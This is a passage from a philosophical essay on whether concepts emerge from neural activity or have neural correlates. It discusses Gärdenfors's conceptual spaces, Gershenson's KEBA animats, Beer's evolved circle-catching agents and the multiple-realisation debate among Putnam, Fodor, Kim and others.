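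Regions can form in a self-organising map, a kind of neural network associated with Teuvo Kohonen. The map is a sheet of units, each of which starts with random values for sweetness, size and any other features the network can detect. For each fruit it receives, the network finds the unit whose values are closest to the fruit's, then moves the values of that unit and its neighbours on the sheet a little towards those of the fruit. After many fruits, neighbouring units respond to similar ones, so apples activate one patch of the sheet and melons another, without a programmer having decided where the patches would be. Because the network matches each input to the closest unit, the units also divide the space of possible inputs into Voronoi regions.

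The sheet has only two dimensions, even when the input comes from hundreds of receptors. Gärdenfors saw this reduction as the step from the subconceptual level to the conceptual one. He wrote that conceptual dimensions "emerge" from self-organising neural systems, and that this claim adds no new entities to the world.

Neurons need not form a visible map for this to work. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, give the example of neurons in the motor cortex, each of which fires most before movements in its own preferred direction. The sum of these directions, weighted by how much each neuron fires, points the way the arm is about to move. The activity of all the neurons is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, but it encodes a point in a space of two or three dimensions. In another experiment, researchers recorded from many neurons in monkeys looking at faces.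 Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the responses, and faces with similar hair and overall shape were close together in this two-dimensional space.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors note that if each neuron responds according to how similar a stimulus is to the one it responds to most strongly, the pattern across all the neurons mostly preserves the Voronoi borders between categories in the original space. This is a reason to look for concepts in the joint activity of many neurons. However, they also say that for most psychological spaces nobody knows the corresponding neural code. One proposal, based partly on brain imaging, is that the hippocampal system, which helps animals navigate, also maps conceptual spaces.

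Concepts may be convex for reasons that have little to do with neural wiring. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) derives convex categories and prototypes from the choices of a decision-maker who can take in only limited information. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, argue that convex concepts generally let two speakers settle on a shared meaning even if they start with different spaces. If either explanation is right, different networks could arrive at similar regions because they face similar demands.

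### Does the geometry favour emergence?

The theory gives the emergence view a vocabulary for describing concepts at a level above neurons. With it, a psychologist can say that a child's region for dogs is too large, or that two people have the same prototype apple but weight sweetness differently, without knowing anything about their neurons.

A Voronoi partition also shows how a concept could depend on a whole system. If the cook learns about a third fruit whose prototype lies near the apple's, her region for apples shrinks, even though her apple prototype has not moved. The region depends on all the prototypes and the weights, so nobody could find it from the apple prototype alone. This is fairly close to what Gershenson meant by a property that arises from interactions.

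But someone who thinks that concepts are mental representations can accept all of this. The prototypes may be items in memory, and a robot's programmer would store them as lists of numbers. Gärdenfors calls the conceptual level a way of representing information, and he holds that words refer to structures in the mind. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain in *Conceptual spaces* that, on his view, the word "water" refers to a region of a conceptual space and not directly to the stuff in rivers. He adds that people build these structures by interacting with the world, so the environment shapes them. The structures are still in the thinker, however. A region could be both an emergent property and an internal representation, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer either description.

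In his early paper, Gärdenfors presented the theory of conceptual spaces mainly as a tool for building representations into artificial systems, and less as an empirical theory. He did not require the dimensions to have any immediate physical realisation, though he thought the theory made some sense of biological systems too. In 2004 he still gave building artificial systems as its primary aim. If a robot sorted fruit well using a conceptual space, that would show that the tool works, but not that human brains contain or produce such a space.

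Gärdenfors's later work on meaning makes more claims that evidence could refute. He now presents conceptual spaces as theoretical entities and supposes that they mirror the structure of thought. He proposes that every content word except a noun draws on a single domain, so no adjective should mean "long and hot" and no verb should mean "walk and burn". He describes verbs with arrows, or vectors. "Push" stands for a force that someone exerts, and "move" for a change of place. A typical sentence describes an event in which an agent's force changes something, as when Oscar pulls a sledge up a hill. He is unsure how widely the single-domain rule applies, but suggests that it at least helps children guess what a new word means.

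### Are natural concepts really convex?

The most detailed criticism is by the philosopher Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. He argues that prototypes do not require convex regions. The region only needs to be star-shaped, meaning that everything between a member and the prototype is also a member. A five-pointed star with the prototype at its centre meets this condition, but it is not convex, because a straight line between two neighbouring tips leaves the star.

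He also points out that a Voronoi partition guarantees convex regions only if distance is Euclidean, and the evidence suggests that distance is only approximately Euclidean, even within a domain. In one experiment, the measure that best fitted people's judgements was between Euclidean and city-block distance, though closer to Euclidean. The choice of measure can also change the result in the fruit example. Sweetness and size belong to different domains, so the usual rule is to add the two differences instead of squaring them. With equal weights, the fruit is then 0.24 from the apple and 0.26 from the melon, so it is classified as an apple instead of a melon.

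Unequal weights on prototypes would be another problem for convexity. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and only a few foxes may be quicker to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by a number that is larger for less familiar categories. With two prototypes, the border becomes a circle around the fox prototype, which leaves a hole in the dog region and makes it non-convex. The weights in the fruit example do not have this effect, because weighting a whole dimension only stretches the space and leaves the borders straight.

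Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, replied that he predicts concepts are convex but never claimed they must be, and that his critic had described ways the prediction could fail without showing that it does. He knew of no psychological data supporting the weighting of prototypes. He agreed that prototype theory alone requires only star-shaped regions, but denied that his claim depends on Voronoi partitions. "Long" and "short", for example, name convex stretches of a dimension that has no prototypes.

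This is a good answer to an argument from mere possibility, but the prediction still has to be judged by particular cases. Hernández-Conde offered the shape of an apple as a counterexample, since an apple has a dent at the top and so is not convex. Gärdenfors rightly answered that the apple itself need not be convex, as long as any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape. But he admitted that nobody can test this directly until someone specifies the dimensions of shape.

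Swans are a harder case because they are black or white, with nothing in between. Gärdenfors replied that colour does not help to determine what counts as a swan, and that people would accept a yellow one if it were otherwise like a swan. That is probably true. But if a theorist can drop any domain that conflicts with the prediction, the prediction becomes very hard to refute. Theorists need a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding which domains count.

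Bechberger and Kühnberger raise a different difficulty with concepts whose qualities vary together. For example, older children tend to be taller than younger ones. If one adds distances across domains, the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A box that covers all the usual ages and heights of children also includes a two-year-old who is 1.60 metres tall. A star-shaped region can represent the correlation between age and height much better. They recommend star-shaped regions for artificial intelligence, but say they know of no psychological data that support them.

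Everyone agrees that some concepts are not convex. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) gives "or" concepts and negative concepts as examples. The region for "not an apple" surrounds the region for apples, so a line between two non-apples may pass through the apple region. Gärdenfors can exclude these concepts because he claims convexity only for natural concepts.

The emergence view could survive without convexity, because a star-shaped region is just as much a higher-level description as a convex one. Losing convexity would be a bigger problem for the search for neural correlates, because fewer limits on a region's shape make it easier to fit one around almost any set of brain recordings. Finding a region that fits would then be weaker evidence of a neural correlate.

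### Where do the dimensions come from?

Whether a region is convex depends on the dimensions chosen. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. On a chart of hue against time, the region for grue jumps from green to blue at that date, so it is not convex. Other dimensions could make grue convex and green non-convex. Scholz and Vosgerau quote Gärdenfors himself asking in 1990 whether people could make their favourite properties natural by picking their own space.

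Gärdenfors argues that people do not choose their dimensions freely, and he traces the dimensions to several sources. Some, such as those of colour and ordinary space, are innate or appear very early. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that this must be so, because a creature to which everything seemed equally alike could never learn anything. Children learn other dimensions as they grow. For example, they confuse the volume of a drink with its height in the glass until they are about five. Other dimensions come from culture, as in societies that treat time as a circle, or from science, which distinguishes mass from weight.

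This answer limits the choice of dimensions but still leaves some choice. A psychologist who builds a space from someone's similarity judgements can test whether it predicts that person's further judgements, and a badly chosen space will fail. In this respect conceptual spaces resemble Dennett's patterns, which an observer may describe in more than one way but cannot invent. The larger problem is how little researchers know about the dimensions. In 2004 Gärdenfors wrote that they had worked out the structure of almost no non-perceptual dimensions, and that this was the main obstacle to using the theory.

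Scholz and Vosgerau object that even the right dimensions would show how minds save effort, not how the world is divided. They argue that the theory cannot distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. A region for unicorns might be as compact as one for horses. This counts against the theory as an account of which kinds exist, but much less as an account of human concepts, since people do have a concept of a unicorn.

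### Abstract and relational concepts

Fruit and colours suit the theory because people can see or taste the dimensions. Gärdenfors, in *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, accepts that people classify most artefacts, such as chairs and clocks, by what they are for. He describes functions through actions, and actions through patterns of force. A beanbag and a dining chair, for example, look very different, but both hold up a sitting person.

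Some relations also fit convexity easily. If one plots pairs of objects with the first object's size on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, the pairs in which the first is larger all lie below a diagonal line, and that region is convex. "Outside" is harder to fit, because a straight line between two points outside a house may go through the house. Gärdenfors solves this by measuring positions as distances and angles from a central point. The points between two places then lie on a path around the house, so "outside" becomes convex. The solution saves the prediction by changing what "between" means, so it needs an independent reason for measuring space that way.

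Family relations fit conceptual spaces less well. Gärdenfors treats kinship as a set of separate classes with only a rudimentary geometry, in which distance could be the number of steps along a branching tree. But a sister and a grandmother are both two steps away, so this distance misses a difference that people easily recognize. Adding dimensions such as generation would separate the two, but the resulting regions may not explain how people reason about relatives.

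Gärdenfors says that abstract nouns such as "law", "inflation" and "retirement" require other domains, and he leaves most of the analysis for later. Researchers therefore cannot yet use the theory to say where the concept of inflation ends or which other concepts lie close to it, so they have no independent description of the concept to compare with a pattern of brain activity.

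## What did simulated animals show about how concepts form?

Nobody knows the dimensions of an abstract concept such as inflation, but the programmer of a simulated animal can choose the dimensions and watch which categories the animal forms. Gershenson did this in the paper where he argued that koncepts are properties. He observed that nobody had yet built Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces into an artificial system. His program, KEBA ("Knowledge Emerging from Behaviour" Architecture), forms regions in a space as a simulated animal gains experience.

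### How KEBA builds a koncept

KEBA starts with fifteen signals, each a number between 0 and 1. Nine describe what the animat is sensing: redness, greenness, blueness, loudness, hardness, and pleasant and unpleasant smells and flavours. Three give the animat's energy, hunger and thirst. The last three show whether it is eating, drinking or doing nothing. The program adds random noise to the sensors because real sensors are inexact. Each signal counts as a level-zero koncept, and together the signals make a point in a fifteen-dimensional space. An animat next to food is at a different point from an animat in the rain.

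A level-one koncept is a ball in this space with a fuzzy edge. It has a centre, an inner radius *r*₁ and an outer radius *r*₂. An input's membership of the koncept, *C*, depends on its distance *d* from the centre:

- *C*(*d*) = 1 if *d* ≤ *r*₁
- *C*(*d*) = 1 − (*d* − *r*₁) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁) if *r*₁ < *d* < *r*₂
- *C*(*d*) = 0 if *d* ≥ *r*₂

Suppose *r*₁ is 0.1 and *r*₂ is 0.3. An input at a distance of 0.15 is a quarter of the way from the inner radius to the outer one, so its membership is 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75. This becomes the koncept's current value. If an input falls outside every existing ball, KEBA creates a new koncept centred on it, with a value of 1. Level-one koncepts supply the dimensions for level two in the same way, and so on for higher levels.

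KEBA moves up a level only when more than one koncept at the level below is active and all of them are stable. A koncept's stability runs from 0 to 1. At each step, it rises by a fixed amount and falls by the size of the latest change in the koncept's activation, which is a running record of the koncept's recent values. If the fixed amount is 0.1, a koncept with no stability needs ten steps without a change in activation to become fully stable. An animat that stays beside a rock will therefore form a koncept of it, but one that hurries past may not.

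Koncepts also adjust to new inputs. The centre *x* moves a little towards the current activations *a*, by the rule

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *ηv*(*t*)[*a*(*t*) − *x*(*t*)]

where *v* is the koncept's value and *η* sets the size of the step. If *η* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.75, the centre covers 7.5 per cent of the distance. The radii change too, so that inputs near the centre shrink the ball and inputs near its edge enlarge it. If food slowly turned from green to red, the koncept would follow it and still pick out food at the end. A sudden change would produce a new koncept instead.

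Finally, each koncept has links to the animat's possible actions, which start at random middling strengths. KEBA strengthens a koncept's strongest link if the animat took that action and the result was good, or took another action and the result was bad. In the opposite cases it weakens the link. To choose an action, every active koncept adds this amount to the total for each action:

value × link strength × (level + 1)²

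The simulated animal takes the action with the highest total. The level-one koncept with a value of 0.75 and a link of strength 1 to eating would add 0.75 × 1 × 2² = 3 to the total for eating. A level-zero koncept can add at most 1 and a level-two koncept up to 9, so more abstract koncepts can have a greater effect on which action is chosen.

### Life and death in the virtual world

The animats lived among food, rocks, lightning and rain. Lightning turned into rain after 10 cycles of the simulation, and rain turned into food after 50. Hunger and thirst rose steadily. Eating food or drinking rain reduced them, and trying to eat a rock made them worse. An animat that stayed hungry or thirsty lost energy, and it died when its energy reached zero.

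Gershenson let three kinds of animat wander through a world that produced these things at random. Animats that did nothing always died after about 4,500 cycles. Animats that acted at random usually died sooner. Those with KEBA learned to eat the right things and had a much higher life expectancy, though some could still die. Gershenson described typical runs and plotted hunger for one of them, but he didn't report the number of runs, average lifespans or other statistics, so the size and reliability of KEBA's advantage are unknown.

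We also learn little about koncepts from the comparison. Gershenson could set the highest level of koncept an animat could form, and he found that animats could survive with only level-zero koncepts, which are just the raw signals. So the longer lives are evidence that learning from reward helps an animat survive, but not that forming categories does. Gershenson accepted that eating and drinking were too simple to need the higher levels, and thought animats would need more complex bodies and actions to benefit from them.

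He also observed relatively few koncepts when there was no noise. Moderate noise produced more, presumably because the same rock gave inputs far enough apart to fall into different balls. With a lot of noise the number fell again, since few koncepts were stable enough to support a higher level. Animats survived noise values of up to 0.5, but beyond that they could not learn and did about as well as those acting at random.

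Animats in the same environment had similar koncepts at the lower levels, but their koncepts differed more at higher levels, which depended more on each animat's own history. A mismatch at the higher levels of KEBA means that the two animats have different koncepts, not that one koncept has two physical forms. If human concepts develop in a similar way, two people's brains should match better for hardness or redness than for ideas they have built up over years.

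### Koncepts that anyone can open

The main problem for Gershenson is that KEBA contains what he said nobody would find by opening a cognitive system. Each koncept is a data structure, so anyone can stop the program, list the animat's koncepts and read their centres, radii and current values. He used the term "data structures" himself, and so does *Behaviour-based Knowledge Systems*, an earlier description of the project. At least in an animat, a koncept is an object inside the system, and its value is a straightforward correlate of its use.

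Gershenson replied that KEBA's koncepts are "metaphors" for the koncepts people observe in natural systems, and that he was not suggesting that nature works in the same way. A model can store something in a form that nature doesn't use, as a weather forecaster's computer does when it stores air pressure as a list of numbers. But if storage is only a feature of the model, the animats give no evidence either way about whether animals store koncepts, so they can't support his claim about natural koncepts. He also wrote in his conclusions that he believed animals and humans develop koncepts "in a similar way as our animats", and if that similarity includes storage, KEBA is evidence against his claim.

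His choice of method caused some of this trouble. He chose not to use robots controlled by neural networks because the networks gave "no clear idea of how concepts might be developed". How concepts develop is much clearer in KEBA, but only because it keeps each koncept as a separate item.

A better defence is that the stored items don't match the koncepts an observer would ascribe. Noise might leave an animat with three balls for food, all linked to eating, where an observer would see one koncept. The balls also have no labels. When rain turns into food, the koncept for rain is still fading as the one for food becomes active, and KEBA can store the combination as a level-two koncept. Gershenson read this as "if food then rain", but elsewhere he described the same regularity in the world as "if rain then food". The reading is his interpretation, because the stored numbers are not a conditional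 in either direction.

This shows that an observer has to interpret what is in the animat's memory, but the memory may still contain a correlate. Someone who had worked out that all three balls respond to food could predict when the animat would eat by checking whether any of them was active.

### An agent that looks by moving

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer avoided stored koncepts altogether. He evolved simulated agents to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, and in 2003 he published a detailed analysis of one of them. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, describes its design. The agent can move only left or right while a single object falls towards it at a constant speed. Its brain has fourteen artificial neurons. Seven receive sensory input, five are interneurons, which connect the senses to the motors, and two drive movement:

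horizontal velocity = 5 × [*σ*(*s*₁₃ + *θ*₁₃) − *σ*(*s*₁₄ + *θ*₁₄)]

Here *s* is a motor neuron's state, *θ* is a fixed bias, and *σ* is an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. The two neurons drive the agent in opposite directions, and it stands still when their outputs are equal. Each neuron takes time to respond to its inputs, so the agent may keep moving one way for a while after its sensory input has begun to favor the other.

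Nobody programmed the connections. Harvey describes the usual method in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*. The experimenter starts with random strings of artificial DNA, each specifying a network, and scores how well each network does the task. The better ones become parents of the next generation, with some random changes, and the process repeats many times. The agents never receive their scores. The experimenter decides what counts as success but not how the agents should achieve it.

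Evolution produced a method that was not obvious from the equations. The agent moved from side to side beneath the object several times before settling under it or moving away, instead of looking at the object and then going to the right place.

To explain this scanning, Beer worked out the velocity the agent would settle into at each position of the object relative to it if its sensory input stayed fixed. This gave him one map for circles and another for diamonds, each showing where the agent would tend to move towards the object and where it would tend to move away. He then drew the agent's actual paths on these maps. Because its neurons respond slowly, the agent could coast through a small region that pushed against its motion, but it turned round if it stayed in such a region for long enough. The scanning consists of these overshoots and reversals, and the differences between the two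 maps explain why the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds.

The explanation also held when Beer changed the maps. Shrinking the central region made the agent avoid more objects, including some it should have caught, and enlarging it at the expense of the surrounding regions made it catch more. He also explained the map for circles neuron by neuron. The contributions of four interneurons added up to roughly the whole map, while the fifth did not seem to matter.

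### Where does the agent tell circles from diamonds?

Beer concluded that the network by itself "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds", in a passage that the philosopher Andy Clark quotes in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. In Beer's view, the distinction arises over time as the network, body and surroundings affect one another. He later generalised the point in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, writing that the proper object of analysis is the whole system, not only the brain. Zednik agrees that the mechanism extends beyond the brain. The map describes how the agent's brain and body would respond at each position, but to recover the scanning, one also needs to know how moving changes the agent's position and therefore its input.

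This is much closer to what Gershenson needed than KEBA is. The agent sorts objects reliably, yet nobody built a separate item for circles into its network, and Beer could explain the sorting without looking for one. Still, the activity of its neurons over a trial must differ with the object's shape. The equations contain no randomness, so an agent that starts from the same place and in the same state will move differently only if its motor neurons behave differently.

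That difference may be hard to interpret without knowing where the object is. Clark mentions that one of Beer's most useful plots combined the output of a single interneuron with the object's height and its horizontal distance from the agent. A researcher who recorded only the interneuron would not have had the two measurements of the object's position.

Any neural difference would also be hard to interpret, because the agent always has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Shape and action go together, like colour and ripeness in the apple experiment of Pohl and colleagues, so a neural signal for "move under it" would look like a signal for "circle". An experimenter could separate the two by evolving agents that had to catch circles on some trials and avoid them on others, depending on a cue.

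Clark's main objection to Beer is that his agent's judgements cannot differ from its actions, because its movements are the only judgements it has. A child playing the circles and diamonds task as a video game may make the wrong move and know at once that it is wrong, just as someone may understand a "Do Not Flush" sign and flush anyway. Beer also held that the agent had decided only when it was irreversibly committed to one response, which happened very late in the object's fall. Clark doubts that this criterion would suit people, who can decide firmly and then change their minds. He suspects that a system that really knew the difference between circles and diamonds would have inner states that code for them.

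### Harder tasks and inner states

Later work on similar agents gives Clark some support. *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* (2012) evolved agents for a simple categorisation task and looked for internal states that stood in for something else. It found none, but the task was a poor test because agents with no internal states at all could also do it well. When a small change made the task more demanding, the agents' internal states did qualify as representations.

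Movement can replace memory to a surprising extent. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* tested agents in situations where identical sensory inputs required different responses. Agents with memory used it, but agents without memory could also cope by coordinating their movements with what they sensed.

In another variant, the agent had to judge a falling block that was either two or four units wide and drifted sideways. A single glimpse does not reveal which way a block is drifting. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) reports that, in two quite different kinds of network evolved for this task, the agents represented their environment more as they evolved. So whether an agent has an inner stand-in for a category seems to depend partly on its task. Most human uses of concepts, such as planning an apple pie with no apples in the house, are more like the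 demanding tasks than like catching a circle in plain view.

Agents with different wiring may still share measurable patterns of influence between neurons. *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) used networks whose neurons fire in brief pulses, as real ones do. The agents had to catch circles and avoid lines. The researchers measured transfer entropy, or how much one neuron's past activity improves predictions of another's next activity. When they compared many evolved solutions, the patterns of influence fell into clusters specific to the task. A map of the wiring alone could miss this sort of correlate. But catching and avoiding require different movements, so here too the clusters may reflect what the agents were doing more than how they classified the object.

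### From agents to brains

Harvey describes such agents as existence proofs. If a robot with nothing hidden inside it can do a task, then the task doesn't need a further ingredient, though he accepts that animals may do it by another mechanism. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, likewise think that models such as Beer's can expose mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations. So Gershenson's opponents can't infer that a frog must have a stored category of prey just because it snaps reliably. They need evidence from the frog's nervous system, and recordings such as those of Lettvin and colleagues supply some.

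Harvey goes further and asserts that some robots have mental states with no identifiable correlate in their artificial brains. He counts a part of the brain as a correlate only if it holds a stable value or pattern for as long as the mental state lasts, whatever the rest of the brain is doing. An agent that scans from side to side might well have no such part, but a correlate could also be a changing pattern, or one spread across the whole network.

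He compares a state of mind to a clock's running fast, which he says nobody should equate with a state of its clockwork. He is right that the two are not identical, since whether a clock is fast depends on the correct time as well as on the clock. But shorter pendulums swing more quickly, so a clockmaker can often fix a fast pendulum clock by lengthening the pendulum. In ordinary conditions, the length of the pendulum therefore tracks how fast the clock runs.

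Evolved agents have one big advantage over brains for testing such claims. A researcher can record every variable in an agent with fourteen neurons and repeat a trial exactly, so a thorough search that finds no correlate of a given kind is good evidence that there isn't one. A failed search in a human brain is much weaker evidence, because electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of its neurons. But a result from one agent may not hold even for other agents. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Beer and two colleagues studied agents evolved for a selective attention task. They found that the task contained many smaller problems, and that different agents specialised in different ways on these problems.

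## Why study concepts at a higher level than chemistry or neurons?

If human brains specialise in different ways, as the agents in the attention task did, two people could share a concept even though their neurons behaved quite differently. A description of their neurons would then leave out what they had in common. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it is the usual argument for giving psychology its own vocabulary. It could also supply the premise missing from Gershenson's argument about neural correlates.

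### Hungry octopuses and bad money

The argument began as a reply to some philosophers in the 1960s who held that being in pain is being in a certain physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, pointed out that the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must then all be capable of that state, and that no creature incapable of pain may ever be in it. The theory was also meant to cover every mental state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, occurs in both mammals and octopuses but with a different physical state in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists.

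Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A table can describe an organism by giving, for each inner state and set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of each movement. The table does not specify what the states are made of, so nerve cells or silicon could fit it equally well. Putnam's view resembles Gershenson's in that the state belongs to the whole animal and people recognise it from behaviour. But Putnam took behaviour as evidence of how the animal is organised, and he did not locate its hunger in the observer.

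Putnam acknowledged that evolution might have arrived at a single physical basis for pain, though he considered this an ambitious hypothesis. He compared it to the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, but which he called virtually identical. However, an octopus's light receptors face the light, while a mammal's face away from it. Whether the two eyes have the same structure therefore depends on how much detail one compares, a point Putnam's critics later emphasized.

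Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than physics. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value, people spend the one with less silver in it and hoard the other. Every payment is a physical event, but people may pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. A physical description of all payments would be a long list joined by "or", and nothing in physics would explain why those items belong on one list. An economist could avoid exceptions by counting each physical form of money as a separate kind, but she would then have no general law about money.

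Fodor argued that even if each particular mental event is a physical event, it does not follow that each *kind* of mental event matches a kind of physical event. People often confuse these two claims, but on his view a psychologist can reject the second without believing in anything non-physical. Fodor treated the second claim as an empirical one and thought it was probably false. But he accepted that if the brain's functional divisions did turn out to match its anatomical ones, the only reasons to study the functional divisions instead of the anatomical ones would be practical.

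### What a list of neurons would leave out

Rosch found that people judge "an apple is a fruit" faster than "a coconut is a fruit". If a neuroscientist could record every neuron in one volunteer's brain while she judged both sentences, the recording would capture almost everything about those two trials, including which cells fired and why she pressed the button sooner for the apple. A second volunteer might show the same difference in speed with different cells. The two recordings alone would give no reason to treat the two results as examples of one effect, or to expect the same effect with robins and penguins.

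The psychological generalisation also covers people nobody has tested. Someone who grew up among coconut palms and seldom saw an apple should be quicker with the coconut. Consistent with this, Machery (2009), in a précis of his book *Doing without Concepts*, reports that when the same person rates how typical things are on two occasions, the ratings correlate at about 0.8, but the ratings of different people correlate at only about 0.5. A fixed list of fruits could not express this generalisation, because each person is quicker with what is typical for her. In Gärdenfors's terms, her speed depends on how far an item is from her own prototype.

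A neuroscientist might find a signal in everyone's brain that grows with distance from the prototype. She could state this regularity in neural terms, but she would have found it by looking for something that varied with typicality, which is a psychological notion. Fodor remarked that even if brains were on the outside of our heads, "we wouldn't know what to look for" without a psychological theory. This is a good argument that we need psychology, but it leaves open whether there is something in the brain to find.

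### Sorting by surroundings and history

Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, accepts multiple realisation but thinks the mismatch between mind and brain goes further, because one neural structure can serve several functions. The hippocampus is best known for remembering past events and finding one's way, but more recent work also connects it with perception, attention and language. Studying smaller structures doesn't always remove the mismatch. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, a single neuron can take part in opposite behaviours, depending partly on the chemicals acting on it. Khalidi grants that a neuroscientist who recorded the chemicals and connections along with the neuron might find the neural correlates of cognitive functions.

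His main argument is that cognitive scientists often classify a state partly by the thinker's surroundings and history. Neuroscientists usually do not, and when they do, they may pick out different surroundings or a different history. Khalidi's example is vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A description of the monkeys' neurons alone would leave out these predators, but a full explanation of the calls includes why the predators prompt them, which depends partly on the pressures under which the calls evolved.

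Neural and cognitive categories may still correspond in practice. A librarian sorts books by subject and a furniture mover sorts them by size, but if most of the big books are atlases, size is a fair guide to subject. Khalidi expects researchers to keep finding many significant correlations between brain structure and cognitive function. He denies only that they will be able to equate the two in every case.

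Khalidi also objects to picturing the sciences as layers, with the small things at the bottom. To explain how lithium steadies a patient's mood, a psychiatrist has to mention ions, neurotransmitter release and the patient's behaviour together. For Khalidi, cognitive science studies a particular system of causes, which may include things of very different sizes. On this view, calling concepts "higher" than neurons is at best a loose way of saying that they belong to a different system of causes.

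### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that the octopus argument describes mental states in less detail than brain states. Putnam described hunger broadly, as whatever makes an animal seek food, but described brains in enough detail to distinguish an octopus's from a human's. Octopuses and humans seek different foods, in different ways and under different conditions, so hunger described in that much detail is a different mental state in each animal. Their brain states, in turn, may count as the same if described as broadly as Putnam described hunger. Bechtel and Mundale argue that mental states and brain states match one to one when both are described in equal detail, and that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison.

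Bechtel and Mundale also point to what neuroscientists do. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped 47 areas of the human cortex after studying 55 species, and he gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. Researchers still use experiments on monkeys to learn about human vision. Those who scan human brains average the results from many people, and Bechtel and Mundale argue that this would produce no results unless people's brains had a great deal in common.

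The point about averaging is weaker than it looks because, as Bechtel and Mundale say, averaging also removes the differences between people. An average can show that most people use roughly the same area to think about fruit without showing that the activity for apples is the same in each person. Bechtel and Mundale's advice to keep the amount of detail equal is also hard to follow, because no common scale exists for comparing a description of hunger with a description of cortex.

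*Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that comparisons between species should not rely on structures inherited from a common ancestor. Humans and monkeys may use similar brain areas for vision simply because they are related, which would not show that vision requires those areas. Traits that evolved separately, like the octopus's eye, provide more useful evidence.

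In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that two systems realise the same function in different ways only if they differ in ways relevant to how they perform it. Shapiro had earlier illustrated the point with corkscrews. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design remove corks in the same way, since both metals are stiff enough, but a waiter's corkscrew works differently from one with two levers. He applied the same standard to an experiment in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. The ferrets could still see, which seemed to show vision realised in a new way. Shapiro replied that the function was less similar than it seemed, because the ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that the structure was less different, because their auditory cortex had developed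 some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.

This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether psychology reduces to neuroscience, but it matters less in the search for neural correlates. Suppose two people compare fruits with prototypes by the same method, but the cells they use are in slightly different places. Polger and Shapiro could treat that difference as irrelevant, like the colour of a corkscrew. But a computer program trained to recognise one person's thoughts of apples might still fail on the other's, because it had learned the positions of the first person's cells. Gershenson's weaker claim, that there is no simple match between koncepts and neurons, could therefore hold across people even if all these critics are right.

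### Jade and the splitting of kinds

Fodor's argument required that the long list of physical forms of money not be a kind. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, agreed that such lists are not kinds but used this point against him. His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of jade samples have all been green, but we then learn from the records that every one was jadeite. We would have no evidence about the colour of nephrite, so we could not call "jade is green" well confirmed. What we learn about some members of a proper kind carries over to the rest, so green emeralds from Africa give us a reason to expect green emeralds elsewhere.

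Kim then asked why pain should be different from jade. If being in pain means being in one of several very different physical states, pain is as mixed a category as the list of those states. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This is true because of how human brains are wired, so it gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians with different wiring. Kim also assumed that a particular pain can cause only what its physical basis causes, which some believers in emergence deny. He concluded that pain splits into human pain, reptile pain and so on, and that the physiology of each kind of creature explains its own kind of pain, which he called local reduction. By the same argument, a general science of concepts would split into a separate science for each kind of creature.

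The philosopher Ned Block had asked what all pains would then have in common. Kim answered that they share a typical pattern of causes and effects, which is all that someone with Putnam's view can require. People may keep using the word "pain" for whatever fits this pattern, just as they use "jade", without the word naming a single natural kind.

Kim is right that a regularity in one creature need not carry over to another, but sometimes we can expect it to for reasons that do not depend on the wiring. Suppose a system sorts things by making noisy comparisons with several prototypes until one is clearly ahead. Whatever it is built from, it will tend to take longer over items near a border between categories, because the comparisons favour neither side by much. Slower responses to these items in people would then be some evidence about Martians who sort this way. Kim could answer that such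 systems have similar causal powers after all and so belong to one kind. He and Fodor would then disagree mainly about which similarities count. The title of Loewer (2009), *Why is there anything except physics?*, comes from a question Fodor asked while defending himself against Kim. Part of what needs explaining is why such different mechanisms ever produce the same regularities.

Local reduction does little to support Gershenson's argument, because a neuroscientist who studies people only needs correlates that hold in people. Kim thought that members of a species are probably similar enough to make the search for correlates worthwhile. But he allowed that the physical basis of a mental state might vary between individuals, or even within one person over time, perhaps so much that the research would not be worthwhile. In that case, each concept would still have a neural basis in each person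 at each moment, but nobody could use it to track the concept for long.

### Is "concept" the wrong category?

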